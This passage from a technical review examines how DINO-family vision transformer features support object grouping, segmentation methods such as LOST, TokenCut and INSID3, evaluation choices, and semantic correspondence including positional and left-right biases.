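Li and colleagues plotted the quadratic probe's predictions at each layer of DINOv2 for their image of three red cars and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped similar surfaces. In middle layers, it picked out the individual car a patch belonged to, and in late layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object.

In a simpler picture of two identical cars and a boat, scores for pairs of patches within one object started near 0.5 and moved towards 1 in deeper layers of DINOv2-Large. The model therefore got better at grouping patches from the same object, but it also got worse at telling identical objects apart. Before layer 12, pairs from different objects mostly had scores near 0. By the last layer, many pairs with one patch from each car had scores near 1.

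Li and colleagues prove that only position can separate exact copies, because patches with the same pixels and the same position embedding get the same output. A probe for each patch's coordinates became clearly less accurate at layer 21, which is consistent with the merging of the cars in late layers, but this evidence comes from a few artificial pictures. *Objects as Addresses* found that certain attention heads still distinguished copies of a zebra at layer 10 of 12 in the base versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Late layers may therefore keep the distinction where a probe on the patch features doesn't detect it.

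### Does the model use this information?

The quadratic probe's scores correlated only modestly with the attention weights in the next layer, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two middle layers shown. Li and colleagues then changed the features directly at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the probe's matrix to extract a "binding vector" from each patch and shuffled these vectors among the patches. After they retrained the segmentation heads, mIoU fell from 44.14 to 39.20 for classes and from 35.14 to 28.19 for instances. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

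They also tried the reverse, replacing each patch's binding vector with the average over its true object. This raised instance mIoU to 37.02 but lowered class mIoU slightly, to 43.59. An equal mix of the original and average vectors raised both, to 36.37 and 44.91.

The shuffling result is hard to interpret by itself, because disturbing any useful part of the features would probably hurt segmentation. Shuffling a random part of the same size would make a better comparison. The gains from the true masks are more specific to objects, but they are small given that the masks supply the answer.

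Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a feature splits cleanly into a binding part and everything else, and that they tested only segmentation and only binding between patches. They don't claim to have shown that object binding causes better performance on other tasks.

### Raw similarity against trained probes

A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on masks can read object membership from the features, but not that two patches with high raw cosine similarity belong to the same object, which is what people assume when they read a similarity map. The example of heads and legs shows how a probe can succeed even when that assumption is false.

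Li and colleagues did include cosine similarity as a baseline and found it worse than the quadratic probe, but their version is a poor test of it. They trained only the number $b$ in

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{x^{\top}y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert} + b\right)$$

The minus sign in the printed formula makes similar patches less likely to count as the same. Without it, the probe could still label every pair "different". Training sets $b$ so that the average predicted probability matches the base rate of 27.4%, which puts the threshold for "same" roughly 0.97 above the average similarity. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so no pair can reach the threshold if the average is above about 0.03. The probe would then score no better than the baseline, however well cosine similarity ranked the pairs. AUC would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

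*Objects as Addresses* makes that comparison for eight pretrained transformers. It uses only pairs of patches on objects of the same category, matched by offset. It selects the best layer for each method using separate images. Raw cosine similarity between patch features reached an AUC of just 0.55 to 0.63, while comparisons using queries, keys or attention weights from the best heads reached 0.62 to 0.81. The study trained no probe, but it used masks to select the layers and heads.

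These numbers are far below the 0.877 that Adeli and colleagues measured for DINOv2 in 2023. The two tests use different features, but the choice of pairs probably explains much of the gap. Adeli and colleagues compared an object with everything around it, near and far, while *Objects as Addresses* compared one zebra with another at equal distances. Raw similarity is fairly good evidence that a patch belongs to an object and not its surroundings, but weak evidence that two patches on zebras belong to the same zebra. Singal reports that even trained probes lose accuracy as patches get further apart.

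*Which Direction to Choose?* (Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2025) reports a similar gap between raw and trained comparisons for named concepts. The study used unmodified features from the last layer of DINO and MAE, and images from Broden, a collection with masks for objects, parts, materials, scenes and textures. For each concept, it compared a trained linear classifier with a method that averaged the concept's patch features from up to 500 images and accepted any patch whose cosine similarity to this average passed a threshold.

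The best trained classifiers reached about 72% accuracy for both models, compared with 50% for guessing. Cosine similarity reached 57.4% with DINO and 62.2% with MAE. Some of this gap may come from the set-up. The trained classifiers had access to more data, and Kaltampanidis and colleagues chose the cosine thresholds on sets where the concept could be rare but tested them on sets where half the examples contained it. They also didn't subtract the average feature before computing cosine similarity, which can matter when all features share a large common component.

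Cosine similarity was much more accurate on textures, at 84.0% for MAE and 74.4% for DINO. For these two models at least, similar features were a better sign of a shared texture than of a shared object.

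## Grouping patches into segments and scoring them

Comparing patches in pairs can give conflicting answers about which ones belong to the same object. A dog's head may be similar enough to its neck, and its neck to its body, while the similarity between head and body falls below the threshold. A grouping method has to resolve such conflicts to put every patch in one segment, so it adds rules, for example about how large objects are or how many to expect. The mask's score therefore depends on these rules as well as on the features.

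### LOST and the patch with the fewest neighbours

LOST, from 2021, returns one box per image. It treats the patches as a graph and links patches $p$ and $q$ if the dot product of their features is at least 0. The degree of a patch is its number of links:

$$d_p = \#\{q : f_p^{\top} f_q \ge 0\}$$

The method then takes four steps:

1. Choose the patch with the lowest degree as the seed.
2. Among the 100 patches with the lowest degree, keep those linked to the seed as further seeds.
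3. Put every patch into the mask whose dot products with all the seeds add up to 0 or more.
4. Keep the connected region that contains the first seed and draw a box around it.

Siméoni and colleagues start from the patch with the lowest degree because they assume that an object covers less of the image than the background, so its patches link to fewer similar patches. The second step, seed expansion, raised the share of VOC 2007 images in which LOST placed a correct box from 38.3% to 61.9%, since a single seed often recovered only the most distinctive part of an object. The exact limit mattered less, with 58.8% at 50 patches and 61.2% at 200.

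The invented picture of two dogs on grass shows how the lowest-degree rule can fail. With the threshold at 0.5, a dog patch has 7 neighbours, 3 on the same dog and 4 on the other. A grass patch has only 3, the other grass patches. The rule therefore picks a grass patch as the seed, expansion adds more grass, and the final mask contains all the grass and neither dog.

Siméoni and colleagues warn that the seed may land on the background when one object fills most of the image. In this picture, neither dog is larger than the grass, but the rule still fails because the dogs are similar to each other and so act as one region of eight patches. Extending the grass to six patches wouldn't help, since each grass patch would still have only 5 neighbours. The grass would need nine patches, more than both dogs together. In effect, the rule assumes that similar objects together cover less of the image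 than the background, which is doubtful for a flock of sheep or a crowded street. It also assumes a fairly uniform background, because a small puddle unlike anything else in the picture could have the fewest neighbours.

LOST's actual threshold of 0 would do no better here. Every similarity in the example is positive, so every patch would have 11 neighbours and the choice of seed would be arbitrary. A threshold of 0 suits DINO's keys because object patches tend to have negative dot products with background patches, as Siméoni and colleagues observed. Features with a large common component would not have this property.

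### TokenCut and the normalised cut

TokenCut, from 2022, splits the whole graph in two. It gives the link between two patches a weight of 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.2, and a weight of 0.00001 otherwise. The cost of splitting the patches into groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the two groups, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$, the volume, is the sum over each patch in $A$ of the weights of all its links. Minimising the cut alone would tend to split off a single weakly linked patch. Dividing by the volumes penalises such lopsided splits, because a lone patch has a small volume.

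There are far too many splits to check one by one, so TokenCut solves an easier problem:

$$(D - W)\,y = \lambda D y$$

$W$ holds the link weights, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each patch's total link weight. The solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$ gives one number per patch. Patches with a number above the average form one group, and the rest form the other.

In the picture of the two dogs, again with a threshold of 0.5, the normalised cut is about 0.00003 for separating both dogs from the grass and 0.97 for separating one dog from everything else. Minimising it therefore finds the boundary between the dogs and the grass. TokenCut then takes as the object the region with the largest absolute value in $y$, which tends to be on the side with less volume. The dogs have a volume of 8 × 7 = 56 and the grass 4 × 3 = 12, so the values on the grass are about 56/12 ≈ 4.7 times as large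 as those on the dogs, and TokenCut would return the grass too.

In their survey of object localisation, Siméoni and colleagues compare LOST and TokenCut using the same version of DINO. TokenCut placed a correct box in 68.8% of VOC 2007 images and LOST in 61.9%. On about 20,000 COCO images, the figures were 58.8% and 50.7%. Both methods start from similarities between patches in the same model, so TokenCut's gains of 7 to 8 points come from the grouping rules.

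The survey also describes FOUND, a 2023 method that identifies the background first and so avoids assumptions about object size. It starts from the patch that receives the least attention from the class token, marks all similar patches as background, and treats the rest as objects. If it started on the grass in our picture, it would return both dogs, though as a single region. On the ECSSD dataset, its unrefined masks had an IoU of 70.9 with the true foreground, close to TokenCut's 71.2 and above LOST's 65.4.

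Normalised cuts can also divide an image into many segments. *DiffCut* (Couairon, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) cuts each side again until the next split's normalised-cut value would exceed a set limit. The number of segments therefore varies with the image, but the limit still controls how fine they are. The features are activations from a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator.

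### One clustering threshold for objects and parts

Agglomerative clustering builds segments by starting with each patch as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters. It stops when no two clusters are more similar than a threshold $\tau$. A higher $\tau$ leaves more, smaller clusters.

The table below shows the result for the two dogs if the similarity of two clusters is the average over their pairs of patches.

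| Threshold $\tau$ | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Everything together |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Both dogs together; all the grass |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | Both dogs together; four single grass patches |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | Each dog on its own; four single grass patches |
| Above 0.8 | Twelve single patches |

No threshold gives the three regions a person would draw. Separating the dogs requires a threshold above 0.75, but at that level the grass has already split into several segments. No threshold separates heads from bodies either, because two patches on the same dog have a similarity of 0.8 whether or not they show the same part.

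Real features have the same problem on a larger scale. A single threshold works only if, across all kinds of object, patches within a segment are more similar than patches in different segments. A bus's wheels may well be less similar to its windows than one dog's head is to another's. Even with perfect features, one threshold couldn't suit both whole objects and their parts, because a dog's ear has to be grouped with its head in a mask of the whole dog but kept separate in a mask of the ear.

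### INSID3 merges fine clusters to fit an example

INSID3, the 2026 method by Cuttano and colleagues that finds in a target image whatever a person has marked in a reference image, handles this by choosing the scale after clustering. The large version of DINOv3 supplies the features. Images are 1,024 pixels on a side, which gives 4,096 patches. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the target image into fine clusters with $\tau = 0.6$.
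2. For each target patch, find the most similar patch in the reference image. If that patch lies inside the reference mask, the target patch's cluster becomes a candidate.
3. Average the features in the reference mask and in each candidate cluster. The candidate whose average is most similar to the reference becomes the seed cluster.
4. Score every other candidate by multiplying its similarity to the reference by its similarity to the seed cluster. Merge it with the seed if the product is at least 0.2.
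5. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and refine its outline.

When comparing the two images, Cuttano and colleagues use features with a component that reflects position removed. They use the original features for clustering and for the comparison with the seed in step 4.

Step 2 uses the unmarked part of the reference for counterexamples. If the mask covers only a dog's ear, a patch on the target dog's leg should match the reference dog's leg, which lies outside the mask. A simple comparison with the average ear feature could still give the leg a fairly high score, since both are parts of a dog. Step 4 requires a cluster to be reasonably similar to both the reference and the seed, and multiplies the two similarities. For example, a cluster with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25 and joins, while one with 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.14 and stays out.

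Cuttano and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions, using the best threshold they could find for each. The scores are mIoU, in percent.

| Method | COCO objects | PASCAL parts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the similarity map | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| One coarse cluster ($\tau = 0.5$) | 50.6 | 31.1 |
| One fine cluster ($\tau = 0.6$) | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Fine clusters merged by similarity to the reference | 54.6 | 48.5 |
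| Full method | 57.6 | 50.5 |

The method in the first row accepts every patch whose similarity to the average reference feature is above 0.55, without clustering. Neither cluster size improves on this threshold for both objects and parts.

Merging the same fine clusters adds about 14 points to both scores. The improvement on parts suggests that even a single part often spans several clusters. On COCO, the mask has to include every object of the class, so the score doesn't measure whether two dogs, for example, are kept apart. Some of the COCO gain probably comes from merging separate objects of the same class.

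Most of the gain comes from similarity to the reference. Adding similarity to the seed, which compares regions within the target image, raises the scores by only 3.0 and 2.0 points. This doesn't measure the whole contribution of similarity within the image, because that similarity has already shaped the clusters. The reference mask supplies a person's decision about which thing to segment and at what scale, which LOST and TokenCut don't have. The score of 57.6 therefore doesn't show that DINOv3 would divide the image into those objects without an example.

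INSID3 averaged 55.1 over nine datasets, the highest in the paper's comparison. GF-SAM, the best earlier method not trained for the task, averaged 47.6. But INSID3 was not the best on every dataset. On COCO, GF-SAM reached 58.7, and SegIC, which had trained on COCO masks, reached 76.1. SAM 3, a recent segmentation model trained with masks, reached 52.9 on COCO when Cuttano and colleagues joined the reference and target into one picture, a use it was not designed for.

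Another test used 4,000 pairs of images in which the target did not contain the marked object. After Cuttano and colleagues applied the threshold from step 4 to the seed cluster as well, INSID3 correctly returned an empty mask for 85% of the pairs. GF-SAM and two similar methods always return a mask. LOST has the same limitation because it assumes that every image contains an object.

### Queries, keys or values

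The choice of feature can matter more than the choice of grouping rule. In the LOST paper, Siméoni and colleagues tried each kind of feature from DINO's last layer on VOC 2007. Keys gave a correct box in 61.9% of images, values in 50.5% and queries in 30.8%.

The low score for queries may be due more to the threshold than to the information they contain. Two other variants, which multiply queries by keys, also scored exactly 30.8%. This would happen if nearly all the dot products were positive, because LOST would then link every patch to every other and draw its box around the whole image. The paper doesn't check this. But when Adeli and colleagues measured DINOv2 using AUC, which needs no threshold, queries did slightly better than keys.

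Rawlekar and colleagues used their 2026 comparison of attention heads to choose better features for TokenCut. They averaged each head's query, key and value similarities, then sorted the heads from all layers into five groups, so that heads in the same group had similar patterns. They picked the group with the most heads from the final layer, assuming that object information is most common in that layer. TokenCut then used the averaged similarities from the selected heads instead of the final layer's keys.

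This raised the share of VOC 2007 images with a correct box from 26.0% to 30.8% with DINOv3 and from 16.2% to 25.7% with DINOv2. For DINOv3, selecting heads within the final layer contributed only 1.5 points of the gain, and adding heads from earlier layers contributed the other 3.3. Using earlier layers therefore seems to matter more than discarding the final layer's less useful heads.

They found that keys are the best single component for selecting heads, but this doesn't show that masks made directly from keys are better than masks made from values. In a separate test of the weights, an equal average scored 19.8% and a mix with 70% of the weight on keys scored 17.9%. The paper reports these as VOC 2007 results, but they don't match its main scores on that dataset, so only the direction of the difference is informative.

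All of these scores are low. With the original DINO, TokenCut placed a correct box in 68.8% of the same images. Rawlekar and colleagues don't explain why their baselines are so much weaker with newer models. A threshold that works for DINO's keys may link the wrong patches when applied to the keys of DINOv2 or DINOv3. Their gains are over these weak baselines, so the results don't establish which feature is best for the newer models. INSID3, which does well with DINOv3, uses the model's output features rather than its keys. It seems safest to compare several kinds of feature and layer on separate images, and to choose a new threshold for each.

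### Colour refinement, SAM and tuning

A mask made of 16-pixel squares has a jagged outline, so many methods refine it. A conditional random field (CRF) and a similar tool, the bilateral solver, use the colour and position of individual pixels to move the outline towards visible edges. Because these edges come from the image, the refinement adds no evidence about patch features.

In the survey by Siméoni and colleagues, the bilateral solver raised TokenCut's IoU on the DUT-OMRON dataset from 53.3 to 61.8, and LOST's from 41.0 to 48.9. A CRF raised a third method's score from 42.8 to 56.7. Refining only one of two methods can reverse their ranking. On ECSSD, LOST with the solver scored 72.3 and TokenCut without it scored 71.2, although TokenCut scored higher when both used it. The solver can also make a mask worse, as it did around a dog's leg in one of the survey's examples.

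Refinement improved DiffCut less, by 1.9 to 3.2 points across six datasets. INSID3 also uses a CRF, but Cuttano and colleagues report no scores without it, so the CRF's contribution to INSID3's score of 57.6 on COCO is unknown.

SAM, the Segment Anything Model, influences the outline much more. It learned from about a billion masks and draws a mask around the points or boxes it receives. GF-SAM uses DINOv2 only to find matching points and leaves the outline to SAM. When Cuttano and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3 in GF-SAM, its COCO score fell from 58.7 to 54.8, but its average score barely changed. A good mask from such a method shows that some points landed on the right object, but it is poor evidence that the patches across the object have similar features.

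Annotated masks can also influence a method through its settings. INSID3 trains no network on masks, but Cuttano and colleagues chose its two thresholds and one other setting by cross-validation on COCO's training images. They used the same values for every dataset, which is fair and more convincing than tuning on each one, but the COCO results still benefit from COCO masks.

### Matching clusters to true classes

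Clusters don't come with class labels, so scoring them by class requires a rule for pairing them with the true classes. The usual choice is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap. Clusters left unpaired add nothing to the score. A many-to-one rule instead assigns each cluster to the class it overlaps most.

The two rules can give very different scores for the same clusters. At a threshold of 0.78, the picture of the two dogs has six clusters, one for each dog and one for each of the four grass patches. The class masks contain eight dog patches and four grass patches. One-to-one matching pairs one dog cluster with "dog", for an IoU of 4/8, and one grass cluster with "grass", for an IoU of 1/4, so the mIoU is 37.5%. Many-to-one matching assigns both dog clusters to "dog" and all four grass clusters to "grass", for an mIoU of 100%.

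Many-to-one matching would also give 100% if each of the 12 patches were its own cluster, because it merges clusters matched to the same true label. It therefore rewards splitting the image into pieces. One-to-one matching avoids this but penalises a method that correctly separates two dogs when the masks show only classes. Couairon and colleagues use one-to-one matching for objects and many-to-one matching for the background. This is a reasonable compromise because a background often contains several unrelated regions.

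Matching can also hide bad clusters across a whole dataset. Siméoni and colleagues sorted the objects found by LOST into clusters and trained a detector to recognise them. VOC has 20 classes, and with 20 clusters the detector's average precision was 29.9%. With 30 clusters it rose to 34.0%, a larger change than the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.8). Finer clusters may fit the classes better, but the matching also selects the 20 clusters that agree best with the labels, and the evaluation ignores detections from the other ten.

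Couairon and colleagues also tested DiffCut without this help, using a version of CLIP to name each segment. On Pascal Context, which has 59 classes, mIoU fell from 56.5 to 24.6. On VOC it fell only from 65.2 to 63.0, and on COCO's objects it rose from 34.1 to 36.0, perhaps because several segments could now share a name. A score with matching measures how well the segments fit the masks, but not whether the method can identify each segment's class.

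### Changing the features and keeping the method

The effect of the features is easiest to see when the grouping method stays the same. Cuttano and colleagues ran INSID3 on COCO with features from five models, choosing new settings for each. The mIoU was 57.6 with DINOv3, 48.4 with Perception Encoder, 45.1 with DINOv2, 39.2 with Franca and 33.2 with Stable Diffusion. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by 12.5 points here, but did slightly worse than DINOv2 with GF-SAM.

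This is fairly strong evidence that DINOv3's features work well for grouping patches, though Cuttano and colleagues designed INSID3 around that model. The ranking of the other models is less certain. When Couairon and colleagues tested whether features could show that two patches belonged to the same class, their image generator's features had the highest AUC, 0.83, ahead of DINOv2's. They used a different version of Stable Diffusion and took the features from a particular layer, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a ranking obtained with one version, layer and grouping method may not hold for others.

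## Matching patches between images

INSID3 relies on matching each patch of one photograph to the most similar patch of another. Researchers also test this step alone, using points instead of masks, in a task called semantic correspondence. Given a point on one object, such as the left eye of a cat, the task is to find the corresponding point on a different cat in another photograph. People mark these keypoints in advance. The test is stricter than most tests for parts because a cat's left and right eyes count as different.

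### The nearest-neighbour test and PCK

The simplest method takes the feature at the keypoint, compares it with every patch of the second image and returns the most similar one. Mariotti, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Jamais Vu*, write this as

$$u' = \arg\min_{v}\,\bigl[\,1 - \cos\bigl(\Phi(I,u),\,\Phi(I',v)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\Phi(I,u)$ is the feature at point $u$ of image $I$. The method needs no training, threshold or clustering, so its score depends mostly on the features. It always returns an answer, even if the second cat's eye is hidden, so benchmarks use only keypoints that are visible in both images.

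The usual score is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK). An answer $\hat p$ counts as correct if it lies close enough to the true point $p^+$:

$$\lVert \hat p - p^+ \rVert < \alpha \cdot \max(w, h)$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the box around the target object, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. If the longer side of a cat's box is 200 pixels, an answer can be up to 20 pixels off and still count as correct. If the cat's eyes are 15 pixels apart, PCK at 0.1 counts an answer exactly on the wrong eye as correct.

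At $\alpha = 0.05$ the limit is 10 pixels, so a match to the wrong eye fails. But the centre of a 16-pixel patch can be about 11 pixels from a point in its corner, so a match to the correct patch can fail too. Enlarging the image before computing the features reduces this problem.

PCK also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose a method gets 2 of 2 keypoints right in one pair of images and 5 of 10 in another. The average over pairs is 75%, but the average over keypoints is 7/12, or 58%. Mariotti and colleagues found that scores are usually averaged over pairs for methods trained on keypoints and over keypoints for untrained methods. They recalculated every score as an average over pairs, which slightly lowered the untrained methods' scores.

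### A match on the wrong leg

A match can pass a mask test and fail a keypoint test, or the reverse. Suppose a method matches one dog's left front leg to another dog's right front leg. The match lies inside the second dog's instance mask, the class mask for "dog", and any part mask that covers all four legs, but it fails PCK if the legs are far enough apart. A match 10 pixels above the tip of an ear may show only sky, so it falls outside the dog's masks, yet it can pass PCK because it is close to the keypoint.

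Some keypoints don't mark parts. SPair-71k, the standard benchmark, has about 71,000 pairs of photographs from 18 categories. Mariotti and colleagues note that its keypoints on boats, bottles, potted plants and television sets are spread around the outline. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (Choi, 2026) lists DINOv2's PCK for each category, including 85.2% for birds and 24.2% for television sets. Similar features at two corners of a screen count as an error under PCK, but they would be reasonable in a test for parts.

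A more informative test would use the mask under each match to sort the matches into three groups: the right part, the wrong part of the right object, and the background. In the invented results below, two models match the right part equally often but make different kinds of errors.

| Where the match lands | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right part | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong part of the right object | 30% | 5% |
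| Background | 10% | 35% |

Model A's matches nearly always land on the dog, but often on the wrong part of it. Model B's matches often miss the dog. An object mask alone would score Model A at 90% and Model B at 65%, while a part mask alone would score both at 60%.

This sorting needs part masks that separate left from right, such as PASCAL-Part's masks for legs. PACO uses one mask for all of a car's wheels, so a match on the wrong wheel would count as correct. Matches on other kinds of object can be grouped with matches on the background. If the target image contains a second dog, a match on that dog's left ear should count as the correct part, because the first photograph doesn't determine which of the two dogs to choose.

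The closest existing measure is in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026), which counts a match as a left-right swap if it is within the PCK limit of the mirror-image part but not of the true one. Swaps made up 32.0% of DINOv2's errors on SPair-71k and 25.9% of the errors of MARCO, a version of DINOv2 with extra layers trained for correspondence. Because MARCO makes far fewer errors overall, it makes about 3 swaps per 100 keypoints, compared with about 14 for DINOv2. The count includes parts as close together as the cat's eyes, but a match within the limit of both parts counts as correct.

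### Positional bias in DINOv3

Two patches in different photographs can also match because they are at the same position in the grid. Cuttano and colleagues found this with DINOv3 when they compared the feature of a keypoint, or the average feature of a masked object, with every patch of a second image. The similarity maps were bright on the matching part, but also at the position the keypoint or object had in the first image, whatever the second image showed there. This happened mostly on plain backgrounds, where the patches have little content.

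To estimate the positional part of the features, they gave the model an image of random noise. Such an image contains no objects, so consistent differences between its patches should come mainly from position. The correction has three steps:

1. Put the features of the noise image in a matrix $F^{\text{noise}}$, with one row per patch, and compute its singular value decomposition, $F^{\text{noise}} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are directions in feature space, ordered by how much of the noise features they account for.
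2. Keep the first $s$ columns as a matrix $B$.
3. Remove these directions from the features $F$ of each real image:

$$\tilde F = F\,(\mathbf{1} - BB^{\top})$$

Suppose each patch's feature has three numbers, one for position (2 on the left, −2 on the right), one for ears and one for sky. The reference patch shows an ear on the left, so its feature is (2, 1, 0).

| Target patch | Feature | Cosine before | Cosine after removing position |
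|---|---|---|---|
| Ear on the right | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Sky on the left | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

Before the correction, the nearest neighbour of the ear is a patch of sky. Real features spread position across more than one number. Cuttano and colleagues set $s$ to 500 in INSID3, which removes nearly half of the 1,024 dimensions of the large DINOv3 model. They don't subtract the average noise feature first, so the correction probably also removes whatever the noise patches share.

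They tested the correction on SPair-71k with nearest-neighbour matching. The scores are PCK, in percent.

| Model | At 0.10 | Corrected | At 0.20 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-Small | 43.8 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| DINOv3-Base | 45.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3-Large | 50.6 | 52.0 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

DINOv3-Base gained the most. Without the correction, it was barely better than the small model, so positional bias was hiding most of the benefit of its size. DINOv2 gained only 0.3 points, and its similarity maps showed much weaker traces of position. DINOv3-Base still didn't score higher than DINOv2 after the correction, although DINOv3 was much better in INSID3's segmentation test. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. DINOv3-Large reaches 61.1 at 0.10 in Wang's tests, but Wang prepares the images differently and averages over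 keypoints.

A further experiment suggests that the removed directions were of little use for matching. Cuttano and colleagues compressed the original and the corrected features to the same number of principal components, the directions along which features vary most. With 32 components, the corrected features scored 7.8 points higher at 0.10. Some of the main components of the original features had apparently encoded position. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that all the positional bias is gone.

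The cause is still uncertain. Cuttano and colleagues suggest that Gram anchoring, the part of DINOv3's training that keeps patch similarities close to those of an earlier checkpoint, may strengthen links between positions where an image has little content. They add that DINOv3's different way of encoding position may also contribute.

INSID3 corrects the features for position only when comparing images, because position can be useful within a single image. For example, it can help to recognise sky, which is usually at the top.

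### Left ear or right ear?

Wang's main test asks whether features can tell a part from its mirror image. For a query such as a cat's left ear, it takes both ears of the target cat and checks which is more similar to the query. With $q$ the query's feature and $p^+$ and $p^-$ the features of the true part and its counterpart,

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \text{share of queries with } \cos(q, p^+) > \cos(q, p^-)$$

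and ties count as half. Guessing gives 50%. The test uses 28,978 keypoints from SPair-71k whose two candidates are at least 0.2 of the box's longer side apart, so it avoids the problem of the close-set eyes.

Wang then separates the cases by position. A cat's left ear appears on the right of the picture when the cat faces the camera and on the left when it faces away. If only the correct ear is on the same side of its box as the query, position agrees with the correct answer. If only the wrong ear is on that side, position conflicts with the correct answer. The remaining cases are ties. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary cosine similarity. The agreement figures were calculated by subtraction from the figures Wang reports.

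| Features | All cases | Position agrees | Position conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 59% | 70% | 34% |
| DINOv3 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| CLIP | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| MARCO | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| GeoAware-SC | 91% | 95% | 82% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and GeoAware-SC combines DINOv2 with Stable Diffusion and trains on keypoints.

When position conflicts, DINOv2 and DINOv3 do worse than guessing because the wrong part usually has the higher similarity. A rule that compares only how far across its box each point lies gets 70% of all cases right, more than either model, though it needs a box around each object. CLIP does no better than guessing in any column, so its cosine similarity seems to carry almost no information about sides.

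Cases of conflict could be harder for other reasons, since the object has often turned. Wang therefore repeated the comparison with the same target image and the same two parts in both conditions, and again within groups of similar viewpoint change. The gap remained. These checks used a different quantity, the odd component of the features:

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(F - \tilde F)$$

In this formula, $\tilde F$ is the feature of the same spot on the object after mirroring the image. The odd component contains only what changes when the image is mirrored, so it is a natural place to look for information that distinguishes left from right. In the matched comparison, its accuracy fell from 86.7% under agreement to 19.6% under conflict for DINOv2, and from 95.3% to 86.2% for MARCO. These are the study's main results, but they don't apply to ordinary cosine similarity.

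The two studies may measure different things, which could explain why the result for DINOv2 seems to contradict the finding that its positional bias is weak. When Wang moved the picture around within a larger frame, the odd component's accuracy changed by less than half a point. This suggests that the errors depend more on the side of the object than on the exact place in the grid. A noise image contains no object with sides, so the correction by Cuttano and colleagues might well miss this kind of bias.

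### Information that cosine similarity misses

A network needs some asymmetry to tell left from right. If it processed a picture and its mirror image in exactly mirrored ways, a left ear would have the same feature as a right ear that looks like its mirror image. Wang made DINOv2 nearly symmetric by averaging its position embeddings, and the weights that turn pixels into vectors, with their mirror images. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.7%, about the level of guessing. PCK also fell, from 57.0% to 10.8%, so the change damaged the model's matching in general, not just its ability to tell left from right.

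MARCO shows that the features can contain information about sides even when cosine similarity doesn't reveal it. Its last stage is a small trained network that enlarges the feature map from 60 by 60 to 240 by 240. In cases of conflict, cosine similarity was right 36% of the time before this stage and 85% after it. Enlarging the map to the same size by ordinary interpolation left accuracy at 36%. When Wang averaged the network's enlarged map back down to 60 by 60, accuracy was still 84%, so the improvement didn't come from the finer grid.

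The small network has no other input, so the information must already have been in the map. But the network combines neighbouring patches, so a single patch may not contain enough information to identify its side. MARCO's advantage is also smaller on other images. On AP-10K, a collection of animal photographs, its accuracy over all cases was 73%, compared with 56% for DINOv2.

Telling two given parts apart more accurately doesn't always produce better matches. Wang used the odd component to choose among the five best candidates for each keypoint, which raised DINOv2's PCK from 57.0% to 59.4%. With GeoAware-SC, the same rule corrected 330 of 88,328 matches but made 315 correct ones wrong.

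Among the keypoints where position conflicts, the rule gave DINOv2 289 more correct matches, but reversing the sign of the odd score still produced a gain of 230. The first answer at these keypoints is usually wrong, so switching to another for almost any reason helps. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the score identified the correct side.

Symmetry is also a problem for features from image generators. Choi took features from the generator FLUX at 31 levels of noise and followed how each patch's feature changed from one level to the next. Matching patches in two images changed in similar ways, but so did the left and right eyes and ears of the same cats. Choi shows this in an example and doesn't count how often it causes errors. *Geometry Matters* (Jesslen, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) reports scores for a subset of SPair-71k that concentrates on symmetric and repeated parts, such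 as the four paws of a dog. On this subset, PCK fell from 52.9% to 42.5% with Stable Diffusion's features and from 53.9% to 42.0% with DINOv2's.

### Keypoints that training never covered

High scores on SPair-71k can reflect training on its keypoints. Mariotti and colleagues built SPair-U to check this. They kept the photographs and added at least four new points per category: extra joints on animals' legs, parts such as windscreens on vehicles, and midpoints between the old keypoints on objects like bottles. They then tested existing methods on the new points, measuring PCK at 0.10.

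| Method | Trained on keypoints | SPair-71k | SPair-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 55.3 | 54.9 |
| DINOv2 with Stable Diffusion | No | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| GeoAware-SC | Yes | 83.2 | 56.9 |
| Mariotti and colleagues' method | Yes | 82.9 | 62.4 |

GeoAware-SC's lead disappears on the new points. Its predicted matches tend to land near keypoints from its training, as if it had learned to detect those points and little else. Choi similarly found that a network trained on FLUX's features scored 80.5% on SPair-71k, compared with 61.1% for the features alone, but on SPair-U the scores were 58.7% and 53.4%.

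The untrained methods are the relevant ones for judging patch similarity. DINOv2's score barely changes, so it doesn't seem to depend on which points the makers of SPair-71k chose. But the exact size of each drop is uncertain, because SPair-U has only 481 images and its points may be harder or easier than SPair-71k's.

### Using the object's 3D shape

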